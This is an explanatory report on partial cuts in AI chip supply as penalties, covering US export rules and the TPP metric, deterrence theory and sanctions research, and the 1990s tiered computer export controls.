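# Partial Cuts in AI Chip Supply: Quotas, Country Caps and Performance Limits as Penalties

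## What can a partial cut in chip supply limit?

A partial supply penalty is a punishment in which a state that controls the supply of AI chips gives an offending buyer or country fewer chips, slower ones, later ones, or the same ones on worse terms. It is milder than total denial, which refuses all further controlled chips. Both are forms of export control, the law under which a government decides which goods may be exported and to where. The United States has gone furthest in rationing AI chips this way. Its most ambitious attempt, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, capped the computing power that most countries could import. The government abandoned the framework four months later, before anyone had to comply, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

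### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means running data through it and adjusting its numerical settings (the weights) until the outputs improve. Each use of the trained model then requires more of the same arithmetic. The largest models are trained on thousands of chips wired together in a cluster, and such clusters are usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

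Governments restrict chips because the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy. A chip is a physical object, so a supplier can withhold it and an inspector can count it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the finest circuit patterns. Chip output also responds slowly to demand, so a buyer who loses one supplier cannot quickly replace it. However, Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which so few firms can make the best chips is already ending.

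### How an export licence works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules. A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS for a licence, and officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy take part in the review. The rules state whether the review starts from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or neither, which is called case-by-case review. Some shipments need no licence because an exception covers them, and some buyers are approved in advance as "validated end users", so they can receive goods without a new licence for each delivery.

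The licensing default affects whether companies apply at all. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one class of chips for China, the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point. A supplier state could use the same effect in reverse, reducing deliveries to a country by making the default stricter, without formally refusing any orders.

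Factories outside the United States make many of these chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad is subject to US export law if certain US technology, software or equipment went into making it. A seller in a third country then needs permission from the US government, just as a seller in California would. BIS extended the rule for advanced chips to all destinations in January 2025 and kept that worldwide scope when it rescinded the rest of the Framework, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A covered chip also stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. The rule presumably works only to the extent that foreign firms fear American penalties or need American inputs.

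### Governed chips and tampering

A governed chip is an AI chip with safeguards or reporting duties that let someone check or limit how its holder uses it. Tampering means disabling or altering those safeguards, or hiding the chip from inspection.

Ansari lists 20 possible mechanisms and sorts them by whether they monitor what a chip is doing, verify what its owner claims, or enforce a limit. Cloud companies already hold billing records that show who used how many chips for how long, but a trustworthy meter on the chip itself still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and another 4 years before enough chips in use would have it. So for now, a "governed" chip is mostly one that is tracked through paperwork. Ansari also thinks tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. He proposes tamper evidence instead, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector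 can find, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on detection. Tamper evidence is a weaker guarantee, but it suits a supplier who means to punish tampering, because the supplier has to detect tampering before imposing a penalty.

### The things a supplier can limit

The most obvious limit is on the number of chips a buyer receives. A supplier can instead cap the chips' combined computing power, which is nearly equivalent as long as everyone buys the same chip model.

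A performance cap applies to each chip separately. It prevents a buyer from getting the most powerful chips, but alone it does not limit how many less powerful chips the buyer can purchase.

Delivery dates are a third control. The January 2026 rule for China effectively limits them by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, which puts Chinese buyers behind US customers in the queue. A quota that rises on a timetable also acts as a delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included such a quota for approved data-centre companies. The agency explained that it had set the steps about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

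A partial cut can also restrict the terms of sale. For H200-class chips bound for China, an independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers and show how it will keep unauthorised users off the machines. The exporter must name any remote users (customers who use the chips over a network without possessing them) in China and seven other places. These conditions do not directly reduce the number of chips, but each one adds delay and expense, and some buyers will give up. A surcharge would have a similar effect by raising the price.

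Finally, a supplier can limit who may buy. Most shipments of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, but according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), no licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a published list of approved entities. Removing one company from such a list would hurt that company without affecting others in the country, which a cut to the country's quota could not do. Eligibility can also depend on where a company has its headquarters or whom it serves. Since November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

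Regulators combine these limits. The H200 rule caps each chip's computing power and its memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data in and out of memory), limits volume, and imposes the queueing and testing conditions. A penalty could tighten any one of these without changing the others.

### Measuring chips in TPP

Most of these limits need a unit. The American one is total processing performance, or TPP. The legal definition, which Mondaq (2025) reproduces, is

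TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication.

At 16 bits, an H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, or 989 trillion operations. Multiplying the operations by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits, the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a maker cannot raise a chip's score just by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, with an asterisk because that figure assumes a shortcut that skips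 zeros in the data. TPP uses the ordinary figure, which is half as large.

With the conversion in hand the numbers in the rules become easier to picture. The Framework's standard ceiling for a country was 790 million TPP, and 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is 50,000 H100s. The threshold for data centres serving companies from arms-embargoed countries is 12 million TPP, which comes to about 760. (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives "about 750", a count it takes from the news site TechCrunch.)

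An H100-equivalent is a quantity of TPP, so the number of physical chips it represents depends on the model. If a country uses its 790 million TPP on chips twice as powerful as the H100, it gets 25,000 of them. TPP is also a theoretical peak and doesn't measure memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP even though it is better for many jobs. That is presumably why BIS added the separate limit on memory bandwidth in 2026.

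### Stock, flow and share

A quota can limit the installed stock of chips or yearly deliveries, and the Framework did both. Its country ceiling of 790 million TPP was a stock cap for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. It counted only chips delivered under it and still installed, so a chip that broke down or left through resale made room for another. The Bureau of Industry and Security also created an exception for small orders with a flow cap, which let any one buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. This limit would have reset each January, regardless of how many chips the buyer already had, so a buyer who used it in full for three years would have received about 5,100 H100s.

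Stock caps and flow caps behave very differently as penalties. Suppose a country has 30,000 H100-equivalents under a stock cap of 50,000, and the supplier lowers the cap to 40,000 after an offence. The country can still buy 10,000 chips and may not be affected for a year. If it already has 45,000, the same reduction amounts to total denial for a time, because deliveries stop until 5,000 chips have failed or left the country. After that, the country can only replace what it loses. Halving a yearly quota, which is a flow cap, has a more predictable effect, at least on a buyer who was using all of it. A flow cap is also easier to administer, because the supplier needs only its own shipping records, whereas a stock cap depends on reliable reports of what the buyer still has.

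A cap can be a fixed amount or a share of something that grows. Under a fixed cap, a country's largest possible share of world supply shrinks as that supply grows, and halves if it doubles. A cap set as a percentage of world supply would keep that share constant. The United States has not used world supply as the base, but it has used narrower ones. Under the January 2026 rule, shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. The Framework allowed certain approved companies to place at most 25% of their own computing power outside the United States and its 18 closest allies, and at most 7% in any one country outside that group. The choice of base matters as much as the percentage. If American customers stop buying the H200 because a better chip has come out, China's H200 allowance also stops growing, without any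 official decision.

### Allocations and penalties

A penalty is a response to conduct, but the Framework's country caps were allocations, which countries received by default whatever they did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called them "uniform default country allocations". A country with a spotless record got the same 790 million TPP as one with a smuggling problem. BIS could as much as double the cap for a government that gave adequate security assurances, but this was a reward for joining, and a country that declined kept its default cap.

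A cap on chip supply can be an ordinary allocation or a penalty, and the amount alone doesn't show which. A ceiling of 50,000 H100s is an allocation if every country has the same ceiling, but it is a severe penalty if the country was due 200,000 before an inspector found disabled safeguards. To count as a penalty, a cut needs a stated breach and a baseline, meaning what the buyer would otherwise have received. If the aim is to change behaviour, it also needs conditions for restoring the old supply.

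The November 2026 rule comes closer to this than the Framework did. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or by adding names to the Entity List, the register of foreign parties to whom exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. Those responses depend on what a country does, but the threats specify no amounts, and import restrictions do not limit chip supply.

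### Chips already delivered

All of these limits act on future supply. A chip that has already shipped keeps running whatever its maker's government later decides, unless it contains a working enforcement mechanism, and Ansari rates such mechanisms among the least mature. A supplier can attach legal duties to installed chips, but it still enforces them by threatening to restrict future supply. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre may need new permission for hardware it has had for years if it begins selling large amounts of computing time to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already providing such access had 90 days to obtain a licence, and those that carried on without one would face "future export restrictions", as quoted by Legal 500.

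A cut hurts a buyer more the faster its stock of chips is growing. Let S be the installed stock, D the deliveries planned for the coming year, and c the fraction of those deliveries withheld. If no old chips fail, the buyer's stock at the end of the year is smaller than planned by the fraction cD ÷ (S + D). Withholding half the deliveries leaves a country that planned to double its stock (D = S) 25% short, but leaves a country that planned to add only a tenth less than 5% short. Withholding all deliveries would leave the first country with 50% less computing power than it expected that year, and the second with about 9% less.

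## Why punish in degrees instead of cutting off supply?

Withholding all of a buyer's chips hurts it more than withholding half, which is a reason to expect total denial to deter better. Most of the arguments for milder penalties come from the economics of crime, which studies how would-be offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. The record of economic sanctions is the source of most objections to them.

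### Expected penalties

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offence, f the punishment, p the chance of receiving it, and U(x) the value the offender places on an outcome x. The offence is then worth

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

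For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty. A 10% chance of a penalty of 100 deters such an offender as much as a penalty of 10 that is certain.

Very harsh penalties appear to be the better choice, because catching offenders takes police and courts, or in this case inspectors, while a heavier sentence can seem almost free. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least by catching very few of them and punishing those few extremely hard. A chip supplier following this reasoning would inspect rarely and cut off all supply for any violation it found.

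Becker's model also includes a punishment's effect on everyone besides the offender. A fine causes society almost no net loss, because the collector gains what the offender pays. Imprisonment causes society a larger loss than the prisoner's own. A surcharge on chips is closer to a fine, but a cut in supply is closer to imprisonment, since the buyer loses the chips and the seller loses the sale. So a supplier has a reason to withhold no more than deterrence requires.

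### Marginal deterrence

Stigler (1974) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that offenders choose how much to offend as well as whether to. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. A uniform maximum penalty therefore removes marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement from committing a larger offence instead of a smaller one.

Suppose a buyer of governed chips can commit a small breach, such as hiding a few chips from inspectors, or a large one, such as disabling the safeguards across a whole cluster. The buyer gains 55 from the small breach and 90 from the large one, and keeps the gain even if caught. Inspectors detect either breach with probability 0.5. The buyer loses 100 if its supply is cut off entirely.

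| Breach | Gain | Expected penalty, total denial for both | Net gain | Expected penalty, small breach costs 20 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Large | 90 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Suppose a buyer gains 55 from a small breach and 90 from a large one, the supplier detects half of all breaches, and total denial is a penalty of 100. If both breaches bring total denial, the buyer's expected net gain is 40 from the large breach and 5 from the small one, so the buyer prefers the large one. If the supplier reduces the penalty for the small breach to 20, its expected net gain rises to 45, and the buyer prefers it instead. In general, to remove the incentive to choose the large breach, the expected penalties must differ by at least as much as the gains. Here the gains differ by 35, so the penalties must differ by at least 70, and the penalty for the small breach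 can be at most 30.

The penalty ladder makes the breach smaller but doesn't prevent it, and the buyer does slightly better from cheating than before. No penalty could stop the small breach at this detection rate, because it would take a penalty above 110 to outweigh a gain of 55, and total denial is a loss of only 100. Better detection could stop it. Once inspectors catch more than 90% of breaches, total denial deters both kinds, and the ladder no longer has any advantage in deterrence.

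Between those extremes, the ladder can do harm. Suppose the detection rate is 0.7 and only some buyers have the skill to commit the large breach. Punishing every breach with total denial has an expected cost of 70 for the violator, which stops unskilled buyers but leaves skilled ones a profit of 20 on the large breach. If the penalty for the small breach is lowered to 20, every buyer commits it, for a profit of 41. If one buyer in four is skilled, the ladder reduces total harm only if a large breach does more than four times as much damage as a small one.

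A supplier can also get marginal deterrence from inspections. Stigler expected the state to pursue large offences more tenaciously, so that both the chance of punishment and its severity rise with the gravity of the offence. If inspectors caught 90% of large breaches and 50% of small ones, total denial for both would leave the large breach worth nothing and the small one worth 5. Tampering with a whole cluster is presumably harder to hide than tampering with a few chips, so the supplier probably gets some of this effect without trying.

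### Credibility

The p in Becker's formula is the chance of being punished. A chip buyer is punished only if inspectors find the breach, officials accept the finding, and the government then carries out its threat. If the penalty is very severe, the government may not carry it out. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and that English courts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries seldom carried out the death penalty for the less serious crimes punishable by death.

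If a supplier imposes a penalty of 100 one time in ten, the expected penalty is 10. If it imposes a penalty of 30 eight times in ten, the expected penalty is 24. A buyer who gains 20 from a breach would come out ahead only under the first policy. To match the expected penalty of the milder policy, the supplier would have to carry out the harsher one in 24% of cases.

These rates are invented, but a supplier has several reasons to hesitate before cutting off all chips. Its chip companies would lose revenue, and the buyer might switch permanently to a rival supplier. The buyer may also be in an allied country whose help the supplier needs on other matters. A total cutoff also uses up the supplier's leverage. A buyer that expects no more chips has little reason to let inspectors see those it has, unless it believes that good behaviour will restore supply. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran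 raised a similar worry, because its main formal remedy was to restore all the earlier UN sanctions at once.

The comparison of 10 with 24 assumes a risk-neutral buyer. A buyer who dislikes risk will give a rare disaster more weight than its expected loss. The two policies would deter such a buyer equally if total denial seemed eight times as bad as the milder penalty, rather than a little over three times. That is conceivable for a government that regards AI chips as vital to its economy or defence. Becker thought that ordinary criminals like risk. Early studies of seven kinds of US felony found that crime usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence, which implies such a preference in his model. Whether governments and data-centre companies share it is unknown.

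### Mistaken findings

Inspectors will sometimes accuse an innocent buyer. It is tempting to conclude that penalties should therefore be small, but the theory is less simple. Stigler pointed out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law no longer protects them from punishment. Let a be the chance that a compliant buyer is punished by mistake, and p the chance that a cheating buyer is punished. Cheating adds only p − a to the risk, so a penalty F deters a breach worth G only if

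(p − a) × F ≥ G.

Suppose a breach is worth 40 and inspectors catch half of all cheats. Without false alarms, a penalty of 80 is enough to deter cheating. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the penalty must rise to 100, and with a rate of 20% it must rise to 133, which is more than the loss from total denial in the earlier example. The compliant buyer's expected loss from mistakes rises from zero to 10 and then to about 27. False alarms therefore make a penalty deter less and harm compliant buyers more. The best penalty is the smallest one that still deters, but when errors are common enough, no practical penalty does.

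Economists have studied this problem most closely in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods, which lowers everyone's profits, and then resume colluding.

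In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this. The firms still punish whenever the price falls too low, because cheating would become safe if they excused low prices. So a punishment can be necessary for the system to work even when nobody has cheated.

Green and Porter give a formula for what a firm can expect to earn, and it carries over to a chip buyer. Let N be the value of a year of normal supply, C the value of a year of reduced supply, k the number of years a cut lasts, and β the weight the buyer gives to next year relative to this one. A compliant buyer's prospects are worth

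V = C ÷ (1 − β) + (N − C) ÷ (1 − β + (β − β^(k+1)) × a).

With N = 10, C = 4 and β = 0.9, V would be 100 if there were no false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, V falls to about 72 if each finding brings a permanent cut, but only to about 88 if it brings a three-year cut. But the shorter cut deters less. If a cheat has a 50% chance of being caught, a permanent cut deters breaches worth up to about 11, and a three-year cut deters breaches worth up to about 4.7. Three years is therefore enough to deter a breach worth 4, and a permanent cut would only increase the loss from false alarms. To deter a breach worth 8, the supplier would need a cut of about eight years.

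A chip supplier has an advantage over the cartel because it can cut off one buyer and keep selling to the rest. The firms in the model cannot single out a suspect, so every punishment hurts all of them. The supplier can also inspect again.

The example holds the standard of evidence fixed, but a supplier can choose that too, which makes mild penalties look worse in theory. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found that some of the best arrangements are "bang-bang", meaning that after each round the players either continue with the best available arrangement or switch to the worst one. *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation, from a 1992 survey, that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is generally less efficient because the wider range is a poorer guide to whether behaviour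 was good or bad. According to the same survey, Porter found that cartels restricted to trigger prices often do best by making the punishment permanent.

Suppose inspectors check the seals on governed chips. Tampering leaves a broken seal 40% of the time and a scratched one 20% of the time. Honest use leaves a broken seal 1% of the time and a scratched one 9% of the time. The supplier wants to deter a breach worth 39 to the buyer. If it punishes only broken seals, tampering raises the chance of punishment by 39 percentage points, so the penalty must be 100, and an honest buyer loses 1 on average. If it also punishes scratched seals, tampering raises the chance by 50 points, so a smaller penalty of 78 is enough, but an honest buyer loses 7.8 on average, nearly eight times as much.

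This is an argument for matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence. A scratched seal might justify another inspection, while a broken one might justify a heavy cut. Green and Porter mention a similar refinement, in which the length of the punishment depends on how far the price fell below the trigger. The bang-bang result isn't evidence against lighter penalties for less serious breaches. It also concerns punishments that the players are willing to carry out, so it doesn't resolve the credibility problem.

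A supplier can also relax the rule itself. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that a cartel generally does best by letting its members produce more than would maximise their joint profit in a single period. The firms give up some profit in good times, but they are less tempted to cheat and need fewer and shorter punishments. Similarly, a chip supplier might drop a minor reporting duty that buyers often break by accident.

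Laboratory experiments give some support to both sides. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had groups play many rounds in which each person could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish others. When players could see exactly what others had contributed, making harsher punishments available increased both contributions and average earnings. When the information was unreliable, allowing ordinary punishment reduced earnings even in the long run, and earnings recovered only when the available punishment was very severe. Moderate penalties were the worst choice in that setting. However, the punishers were individual players using their own judgement, and a government with a published procedure might do better.

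Other experiments support patience. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. The experimenters randomly reversed some of the players' intended moves. Where cooperation could be sustained, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate for a first defection. FORRT's database of replications lists one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that players used more lenient strategies when their information was imperfect.

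A supplier can be lenient at first and still punish heavily later, because waiting improves the evidence. If an inspection flags 50% of cheats and 10% of honest buyers, a cheat is five times as likely as an honest buyer to get one bad result. A cheat is 25 times as likely to get two in a row, provided the errors are independent. If the same faulty sensor causes both results, the second adds little evidence. Stigler compared setting a penalty to a statistical problem in which the state estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a growing sample of behaviour. A first offence may be almost an accident. This supports raising penalties for repeat offences, although waiting for more evidence also gives a real cheat more time.

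### Ostrom's evidence on graduated sanctions

The best-known field evidence for penalty ladders comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that managed a shared resource, such as a pasture, forest or irrigation canal, without exhausting it. Her long-lasting cases included a Swiss alpine village, Japanese village forests, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, and some of these institutions had survived for centuries. She identified eight features that they tended to share, including graduated sanctions, which are penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

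The first penalties were often surprisingly small. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules could demand a little cash or saké, while the community could still ostracise or banish a serious offender. Ostrom thought a small fine was useful because it showed the offender that the guards were watching and reassured everyone else that cheats got caught. A heavy fine on someone who broke a rule in an unusual emergency might only cause resentment.

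Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found her principles well supported.

But these cases cannot isolate the effect of graduated penalties. Ostrom's successful communities had most of the eight features together, and the failures she compared them with lacked several at once. Their members also wrote their own rules and could easily watch one another during ordinary work. A chip supplier writes the rules for others and has to inspect hardware in a foreign country, perhaps over the objections of its government. Her evidence shows that small first penalties are compatible with lasting compliance where detection is good and people accept the rules, but not that they would produce compliance among governments competing over AI.

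### The case for a sudden cut-off

The standard reference on economic sanctions advises against punishing in degrees. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg told governments to "slam the hammer, don't turn the screw", mainly because slow sanctions give the target time to find other suppliers and rally support at home.

Gradual cuts can hurt a country less than a sudden one because they give it time to find other sources. Suppose a country imports 100 units of chips a year and, once a dispute begins, can replace another 20 units each year from elsewhere. A sudden total cut-off leaves it short by 100 units in the first year, then 80, 60, 40 and 20, for a total of 300 over five years. If the supplier instead cuts 20 more units each year, the country is short by only 20 each year, for a total of 100. The shortage may be even smaller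 if the country stockpiles, since it can use a published schedule of penalties to prepare. This example assumes that the country tries as hard to find replacements after a small cut as after a large one. If it tries less while it still receives most of its chips, gradual penalties lose less of their force.

A buyer can also decide that a breach is worth a small penalty. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy. In the worked example above, the buyer likewise expects to lose 10 for a breach worth 55, and a rich government might accept that loss. Penalties that rise with each breach reduce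 this problem, but a buyer can still commit the first few breaches while the penalties are small.

Each step also invites bargaining. Exporters will lobby against the next cut, and the buyer can offer a partial remedy whenever a cut is due. If a government has an 80% chance of carrying out each of four steps, it has only a 41% chance of completing all four. Cutting off supply in a single decision might be harder, but the government would have to win the argument only once. Making the steps automatic would help, but it would leave less room to correct a mistaken finding.

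It is less clear how far the sanctions record supports sudden action. Hufbauer and his co-authors examined 204 episodes, mostly from the twentieth century. They scored each from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By that measure, 34% of all episodes succeeded, compared with 51% of those seeking a modest change of policy and 31% of those seeking to weaken the target's military. A demand to restore disabled safeguards might fall into either category, depending on whether it affects the target country's military power.

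These scores involve a lot of judgement. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases and accepted only five. He attributed many of the others to military force.

The record also leaves out cases in which deterrence worked. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that many targets give in when threatened, so sanctions are imposed mainly on targets that have already decided to resist. A success rate based on imposed sanctions therefore understates what threats achieve. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) tried to correct for this by assembling 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that include threats as well as imposed sanctions. The Global Sanctions Data Base (Felbermayr et al., 2020) covers 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, but it includes only sanctions that came into force.

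Comparisons between gradual and sudden sanctions are unfair even with many cases, because governments choose the pace to suit the target. They may act suddenly against a weak country that depends on them, and slowly against a strong one or one whose trade they value. The weak country would probably have given in either way. The outcome also affects how an episode is classified. If a target complies after the first small penalty, the case goes into the record as a single limited sanction, so the episodes that look like long, gradual escalations are the ones in which the early steps failed.

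## What did earlier tiered and stepwise restrictions achieve?

Statistics on sanctions don't show how each penalty worked, so it helps to examine a few regimes closely. In the 1990s the United States sorted countries into tiers for computer exports. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure for members that exceed its limits. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set numerical limits on uranium and one very large penalty for breaking them.

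| | US computer controls | Montreal Protocol | Iran agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Speed of each computer sold without a licence | Each member's production and consumption of listed chemicals | Iran's enriched uranium and the machines that make it |
| Decision-maker | The US president, with notice to Congress | The meeting of all members, advised by a committee | Any participant, unless the UN Security Council voted to stop it |
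| Response to a breach | Fines for sellers, demands to return machines | Aid, then a caution, then possible loss of treaty rights | Return of all the earlier UN sanctions |
| Outcome | The main ceiling rose 27-fold in six years | Russia missed its deadline, then closed its plants with foreign money | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019, and sanctions returned in 2025 |

### US computer exports from 1996

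The US government restricted exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design weapons and simulate nuclear tests. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters needed a licence for anything above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. President Clinton announced a new system in October 1995. It took effect in January 1996 and had four tiers:

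- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and Africa, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers above 2,000.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

The AI Diffusion Framework later used tiers too, but it grouped countries differently.

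Officials assigned each country to a tier using six criteria, including its weapons programmes, its own export controls and its licensing history. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, listed them in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). Several of the criteria depend on a country's conduct, so the government could have punished a country by moving it to a stricter tier. However, McLoughlin and Fergusson name two countries that were moved, Romania and Latvia, and both went to more lenient tiers.

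The ceilings capped each computer's performance, so a country could buy any number of computers below them. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 of these computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Exporters could also apply for licences to sell faster machines. In the 1997 fiscal year, the Commerce Department approved 42 applications and denied 6, and exporters withdrew the other 77.

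### Why the ceilings kept rising

The ceilings came largely from a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for a range of speeds where a ceiling would be enforceable and useful. The bottom of the range was the speed below which the government could no longer stop computers from spreading. The top was the lowest speed needed for important military uses that those slower computers could not handle.

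Goodman and colleagues put the bottom of the range for the ceiling at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000. In 1995, a ceiling between 5,000 and 7,000 could still protect both groups. By 1997 it would be too late to protect the research uses, and by 2000 the operational ones as well. They recommended reviewing the ceiling at least once a year.

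In their analysis, a computer was hard to control if it was small, easy to upgrade, and sold in large numbers through many dealers. Customers began replacing a model with newer ones about two years after it came on the market, and the maker then lost track of the old machines.

The government raised the ceiling for civilian buyers in tier 3 five times:

| Announced | Ceiling (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
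| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The ceiling doubled about every 15 months on average. In August 2000 the government also dropped the separate ceiling for military buyers, so the limit that applied to them rose 95-fold over the same six years, from 2,000 to 190,000.

Officials based the new ceilings on the computers that companies were about to sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so the government chose 28,000. It based the 2002 ceiling on servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. IT World Canada reported that when GAO later surveyed ten companies, only one had such a server. The government had therefore raised that ceiling before the computers it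 cited were widely available.

GAO had doubted the reasoning from the start. In 1998 it complained that Goodman and colleagues offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Their criteria were also loose, putting the number of units at which tracking became difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. They had not assessed how countries such as China could use the computers for military purposes, although this was part of their assignment. Goodman said the government had not collected the necessary data.

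GAO also found few foreign alternatives. Three Japanese companies competed with American makers worldwide, while one German and one British company sold mainly in Europe. Japan, Germany and Britain all had their own export controls. The fastest confirmed Chinese and Indian computers ran at roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. The Commerce Department replied that foreign competition was an outdated test in a global market.

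They were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether a country could buy equivalent computers elsewhere, and found that it mostly couldn't. Goodman and colleagues focused more on American computers that reached the country through dealers and resale. A chip supplier has to consider both foreign substitutes and resale. Its position is stronger in one respect, because advanced AI chips are specialised data-centre products, whereas the processors that exceeded the 1990s ceilings were also used in ordinary office computers.

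### Clusters and the change of unit

By the end of 2000, GAO thought the controls had failed. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (GAO, 2000) describes clustering as the main problem. People had already linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, while the ceiling for a single computer was 28,000. Industry was about to sell a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000. Three would total 72,000, and a buyer in a tier 3 country could import each one without a licence. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, was already running a cluster.

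Staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without the software that came with a commercial supercomputer, users had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended mainly on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved from memory or between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that computers' actual performance could differ from their ratings by a factor of two. Commerce's technical advisers considered three replacements, but none would have solved the clustering problem.

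In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a new unit of computer performance called "adjusted peak performance". It is a weighted count, in trillions per second, of additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulations need. A buyer could still assemble a cluster from computers that were each below the new limit.

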